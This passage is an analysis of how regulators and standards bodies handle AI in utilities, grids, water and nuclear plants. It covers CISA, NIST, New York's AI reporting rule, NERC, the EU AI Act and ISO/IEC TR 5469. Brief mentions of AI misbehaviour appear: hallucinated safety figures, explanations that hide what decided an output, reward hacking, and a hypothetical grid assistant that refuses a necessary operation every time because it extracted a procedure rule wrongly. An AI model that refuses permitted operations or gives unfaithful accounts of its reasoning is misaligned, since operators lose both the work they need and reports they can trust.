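CISA and its partners write that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, because AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and a hallucination would give operators false information. "Safety" here means functional safety, so the statement clearly covers an LLM that decides whether to shut down a reactor. It less clearly covers an assistant that gives a line limit to an operator, who then makes the decision. A cautious utility would apply it to any LLM answer that staff might use in a safety decision without checking.

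A utility can also acquire AI unintentionally, because some OT devices now come with it built in. These devices may need an internet connection to work. CISA advises buyers to demand a list of each product's software components and details of where any AI model runs. It also advises them to ask whether the product can work without a constant link to the vendor, and to set terms for the vendor's use of plant data. These demands add to the contract terms on disclosure and disabling AI features described in the previous section. A large utility may be able to insist on all of them, but a small waterworks buying one pump controller has little bargaining power.

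The advice on explanations is less consistent. CISA and its partners suggest that operators ask for AI outputs that clearly document how the system reached its decision. But they also say it is an open question whether explanation tools, which mostly serve AI developers, would be adequate for operational technology. The doubt is well founded, since LLMs' explanations often leave out what determined the answer.

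A worked example applies the principles to a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and to raise overall equipment effectiveness by 10%. The example lists only one risk, that staff might replace equipment too early. A missed failure would be more dangerous, and none of the three targets directly measures missed failures. A utility that copies the example should add a target for the share of real failures the model must predict.

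CISA also acknowledges that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure. The three technical documents it lists, all from the European standards body ETSI, concern security and don't help a utility decide what error rate to accept from a model.

### What US authorities have done

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, covers AI in any industry. In April 2026 NIST announced that it would develop a version for critical infrastructure, called a profile. According to *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), the profile will point operators to specific risk management practices and help them tell suppliers what they need. It will address deterministic behaviour, explainability, fail-safe operation and graceful degradation (losing performance gradually instead of failing all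 at once).

Some of the note's examples would help with problems described earlier. One is a plant monitor that checks for conditions outside the range in which engineers verified it, a check the load forecaster needed in the winter storm. Another is an optimizer that alerts supervisors as its performance falls. In the note, NIST asks industry for current uses, gaps in existing guidance and sources of confusion, but sets no date for a draft. Until NIST publishes the profile, utilities will have no tests for whether they meet the note's goals.

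The 2023 executive order on AI directed the federal agencies that oversee each sector to assess the risks of using AI in critical infrastructure, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Some states have since acted on their own. A 2025 Montana law requires anyone who lets AI control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy that takes account of NIST's voluntary framework or a similar one.

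On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission launched an audit of how gas, water and electric utilities use AI, citing a risk in their "growing dependency" on the technology (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The growing uses include facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service (King, 2026, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*).

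New York utilities must report twice a year how they use AI and which kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The first reports were due within 60 days, or around mid-November. Officials' concerns include privacy and the risk that models will fabricate information. National Grid, a large utility, said it would provide the required inventory and pointed to its existing policies on customer data.

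Regulators need an inventory of AI tools before they can do much else, although it does not make the tools more accurate. If several utilities report using the same vendor's outage model, for example, the commission can ask all of them about a fault that one has found. But the danger depends more on how staff use a model's output than on the type of model. The reports would be more useful if they also covered whether a person approves each output, what happens when the AI fails, and how many errors staff have caught.

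### Reliability rules that already apply to AI

NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, published a white paper in November 2024 on AI and machine learning in real-time grid operations. It treats AI mainly as support for operators. Like NERC's other white papers, it creates no obligations, and no mandatory standard for AI in the control room appears to have followed it. NERC's most visible work on AI since then has concerned data centres as customers, including a September 2025 alert that recommended how grid companies should study and connect very large loads.

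NERC's ordinary standards become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them, and fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. Several of them would apply to the hypothetical line whose limit was 900 MW and not 1,100:

| Existing duty | How it bears on the false limit |
|---|---|
| Owners must document how they rate their lines and equipment | The owner should have a reliable record of 900 MW |
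| Operators must keep the grid within its limits | An overload may be a violation even if an LLM caused it |
| Companies must address the quality of real-time data and analysis | They need a procedure for doubtful inputs |
| Certified people must fill key control-room positions | An AI system cannot take over the position |

These duties have the advantage of not depending on any definition of AI. But auditors check only a sample of records, sometimes years after the event, and a copied figure in the right units may look normal to them. The standards also mainly cover the high-voltage grid, so they would not normally apply to 10,000 car chargers on local wires, even though those chargers could together add 70 MW of demand.

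US water rules work in a similar way. A treatment works has to meet its disinfection requirements however it chooses the chlorine dose. Using the 0.6 mg/L target from the earlier example would therefore break the rules on a cold day, and nobody would need to prove that an AI system recommended it.

### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component performs a safety function or would endanger health, safety or property if it failed.

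An explanatory passage in the Act seems to narrow this definition. It describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect equipment or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. Its examples include monitoring water pressure, and it excludes tools used only for cybersecurity. The two descriptions fit some systems better than others:

| AI system | Likely status |
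|---|---|
| Watches water pressure and warns of a burst pipe | High-risk |
| Sets the chlorine dose | Unclear: a failure endangers health, but the works needs dosing to function |
| Forecasts load for a battery, with a separate relay protecting the transformer | Probably not high-risk |
| Searches maintenance manuals | Usually not high-risk |

The second row is awkward because a closed-loop dosing controller can do more direct harm than a pressure monitor. A utility would be unwise to rely on the narrower description to avoid the Act's duties. The Act also has an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk and only do something limited, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for an assessment by a person. The provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must document why the exemption applies.

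For a high-risk system, the provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, write technical documentation and build in automatic logging. The instructions must state how accurate the system is. People must be able to oversee the system, interpret its outputs and stop it. For infrastructure systems, the provider can check its own compliance without an outside assessor.

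The utility, as the user, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. That minimum is short for maintenance. If a model rates a transformer as healthy in January and the transformer fails the following winter, the utility may already have deleted the logs. A utility can also become a provider, for instance by adapting a general-purpose chatbot to monitor a safety hazard. It would then take on the provider's longer list of duties.

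People affected by some high-risk AI decisions can demand an explanation, but the Act excludes infrastructure systems from that right. This is sensible, since a decision that affects a whole town is hard to treat like one person's loan refusal. Any explanation therefore has to reach the public through the utility or a regulator. Providers must report the most serious infrastructure incidents within two days of learning of them. The duty covers a "serious and irreversible" disruption, along with deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment. A near miss would not count, and a blackout that ended after an hour and hurt nobody might not either.

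These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027, largely because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready. For AI safety components in certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already in service by the deadline are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. A private utility that installs a pressure monitor in November 2027 could therefore face fewer obligations than one that installs an identical monitor in January 2028.

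### How nuclear regulators approach AI

Nuclear plants have some of the strictest existing rules. In the United States, an operator can change a plant without prior approval only if the change meets several criteria. One is that the change must not create the possibility that equipment important to safety could malfunction with a result not covered in the plant's safety analysis. An operator would struggle to show this for an AI controller whose possible failures nobody can list. An assistant that searches documents changes no equipment, which helps explain why plants could adopt such tools first.

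In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada published a joint paper on developing AI for nuclear applications. It recommends, but does not require, that developers start from established nuclear safety engineering, consider how people will work with the system, and manage the model throughout its life. Developers should also provide more evidence when a failure would have worse consequences or when the AI acts with more autonomy. A reactor controller would therefore face much more scrutiny than a document assistant, even if both contained the same model.

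The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then had the Southwest Research Institute review where the commission's guides fit AI poorly. Some guides assume that a person performs a task. Others describe testing before a plant starts up but could miss an AI system that needs retesting after each update. These gaps suggest that general principles can apply to new technology better than detailed instructions can, but inspectors still need the instructions to decide whether a particular test is good enough.

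### Standards for safety and assurance

Engineers who want more specific help can turn to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI that two international standards bodies published in January 2024. It contains no requirements, so a vendor cannot meaningfully claim to comply with it. Its most useful idea is to sort AI by its relationship to the safety system:

| Usage level | Relationship to the safety system | Example |
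|---|---|---|
| A | The AI is part of it | A trained model that decides when to trip a pump |
| B | Engineers use the AI only to develop it | An LLM that drafts the trip logic |
| C | The AI is outside it but can affect it indirectly | A load forecaster whose errors make a relay act more often |
| D | The AI is outside it and cannot affect it | An isolated assistant that answers billing questions |

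Level C is easy to overlook. In the earlier battery example, one overload a year led to an unprotected overload about once in 1,000 years. If drift in the forecaster raises the number of overloads to 20 a year, an unprotected one happens about once in 50 years, although the relay is as reliable as before. The utility therefore has to monitor the forecaster to keep its safety calculation valid, even though the forecaster performs no safety function.

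The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I with existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods to fill the gaps in those standards, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. A small set of learned rules that an engineer can read might belong in Class I, while an LLM that decides when to shut down a plant would be hard to place outside Class III.

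ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440, to turn these ideas into requirements, with separate parts for guidance and examples. It was still in draft in 2025, so a buyer who sees it cited in a sales brochure should ask which version the vendor used and who checked the result.

In 2023, DNV, a Norwegian company that inspects and certifies industrial equipment, published DNV-RP-0671, a recommended practice for assuring AI-enabled systems. Following it means making claims about a system and supporting them with evidence, much like an assurance case. A utility can make the practice binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract, which may be the quickest way to get enforceable requirements. The contract still has to state the acceptable error rates for the particular plant.

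### False outputs, unexpected behaviour and explanations compared

| Source | Force | False outputs | Unexpected behaviour | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners | Voluntary | Keep LLMs out of safety decisions | Set safe bounds and revert to non-AI control | Explore tools, which may not be adequate |
| Sheh and Stanley | Plan for voluntary guidance | Test and verify | Monitor for unfamiliar conditions, degrade gracefully | Give traceable reasons |
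| EU AI Act | Binding from December 2027 | State the system's accuracy | Monitor the system in service | Let users interpret outputs |
| NERC standards | Binding | Address poor data and analysis | Stay within limits whatever the cause | No AI-specific duty |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Information only | Match evidence to the safety role | Consider drift and reward hacking | Consider transparency as a risk factor |

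None of these documents sets a maximum hallucination rate. A single maximum for every use would make little sense, because a wrong billing answer and a wrong line limit do different harm. But without a maximum for each use, a vendor that must state its system's accuracy can comply by honestly reporting a poor result, and the utility still has to decide whether that result is good enough.

Regulators and standards bodies cover unexpected behaviour well when a single system drifts or fails, but much less when many systems interact. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine interactions with other AI systems where relevant. However, ordinary car chargers would probably not count as safety components, and each manufacturer has data only on its own chargers. A grid operator is better placed to study the combined effect, if someone tells it how the chargers respond to prices.

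The documents call for explanations that people can understand or trace, but they do not set a test of whether those explanations are true. A utility could add such a test to its contract, for example by requiring the vendor to change the inputs that an explanation names as decisive, run the model again and report how often the output changes as the explanation implies.

### Do utilities need new rules?

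Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper published on 3 December, that the time to act is now because utilities and other operators are adopting AI faster than anyone is managing its risks. They think changing course will become difficult and very expensive once AI is part of core operations. They also expect AI to replace staff gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats that they still struggle to contain. They think the money now flowing into AI could pay for safeguards, but only for a limited time.

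The internet comparison is weaker for accidents than for attacks, because an attacker, unlike a faulty forecasting tool, keeps looking for new weaknesses. In both cases, though, reversal is difficult, because a utility that has scrapped its conventional controllers and moved its experienced operators to other jobs cannot restore either in a week. Pendleton and colleagues also describe AI as becoming essential to managing the grid. This goes somewhat further than the public evidence, as most of the tools that grid operators have disclosed still forecast, advise or process requests. That is a reason to set conditions soon, while the tools are still easy to turn off.

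Opponents of new rules can reply that existing rules already forbid the outcomes that matter. Grid companies must respect line limits, waterworks must disinfect water, and nuclear operators must analyse changes. Regulators know how to enforce these duties, and a rule about chlorine will not become outdated when a vendor releases a new AI model. A separate AI regime could also divert engineers from testing the plant to arguing over whether software counts as AI.

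This approach works best where someone can measure the result quickly. It is weaker for errors that don't violate a rule, such as near misses, because the next utility to buy the same assistant learns nothing from them. Under existing rules, it is also hard to tell when one vendor's update has introduced the same error at 20 companies.

Delay also carries risks. While a utility waits to use a better fault detector, it keeps missing faults that the new one would find. Requiring approval for every version could be worse. If a vendor released an update every 90 days and a regulator took 60 days to approve it, the newest version would be waiting for approval two-thirds of the time, even when it fixed a known defect. The EU's postponement also shows that legal duties can be delayed when they are due before the standards that explain how to meet them are ready.

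Some people in the industry want firm requirements but worry that regulators will apply them to the wrong things. In an RTO Insider opinion column, *AI Has to be Reliable Before We Trust it with our Grid*, Knuckey (2026) argues that treating all AI as one technology risks "regulating the wrong thing". Knuckey asks for AI that gives the same answer to the same question, draws on structured knowledge, flags questions it cannot answer, and lets operators trace its reasoning to source documents. In one demonstration, an AI system refused to open a disconnector, a switch that isolates equipment, because a circuit breaker had to open first. The system had taken that rule from the utility's written procedure, without an engineer coding it.

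Those four requirements would suit a control room better than a general ban or permission. But the column draws heavily on staff of GlobalLogic and Hitachi Energy, which sell systems of this kind. The rules that software extracts from a procedure can also be wrong. If the software missed an exception on the procedure's next page, the system would refuse a necessary operation every time, while correctly citing its source. Knuckey does mention that experts need to check the extracted knowledge, which for old substations means sorting through decades of handwritten notes.

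Record-keeping is probably the new duty that is easiest to justify, because it would delay few tools and would help with errors that existing rules miss. Regulators could require utilities to keep the logs described in the previous section for any AI recommendation that affects equipment, and to report near misses without penalty. Keeping these records might also speed adoption, since Wilden reports that outputs nobody can audit are already holding back wider use. For an assistant that handles 200 requests a day at 20 kilobytes each, a year of records would total about 1.5 gigabytes. Reading them would cost far more than storing them, so a regulator could ask for a random sample each quarter, plus every case in which an operator overruled the AI.
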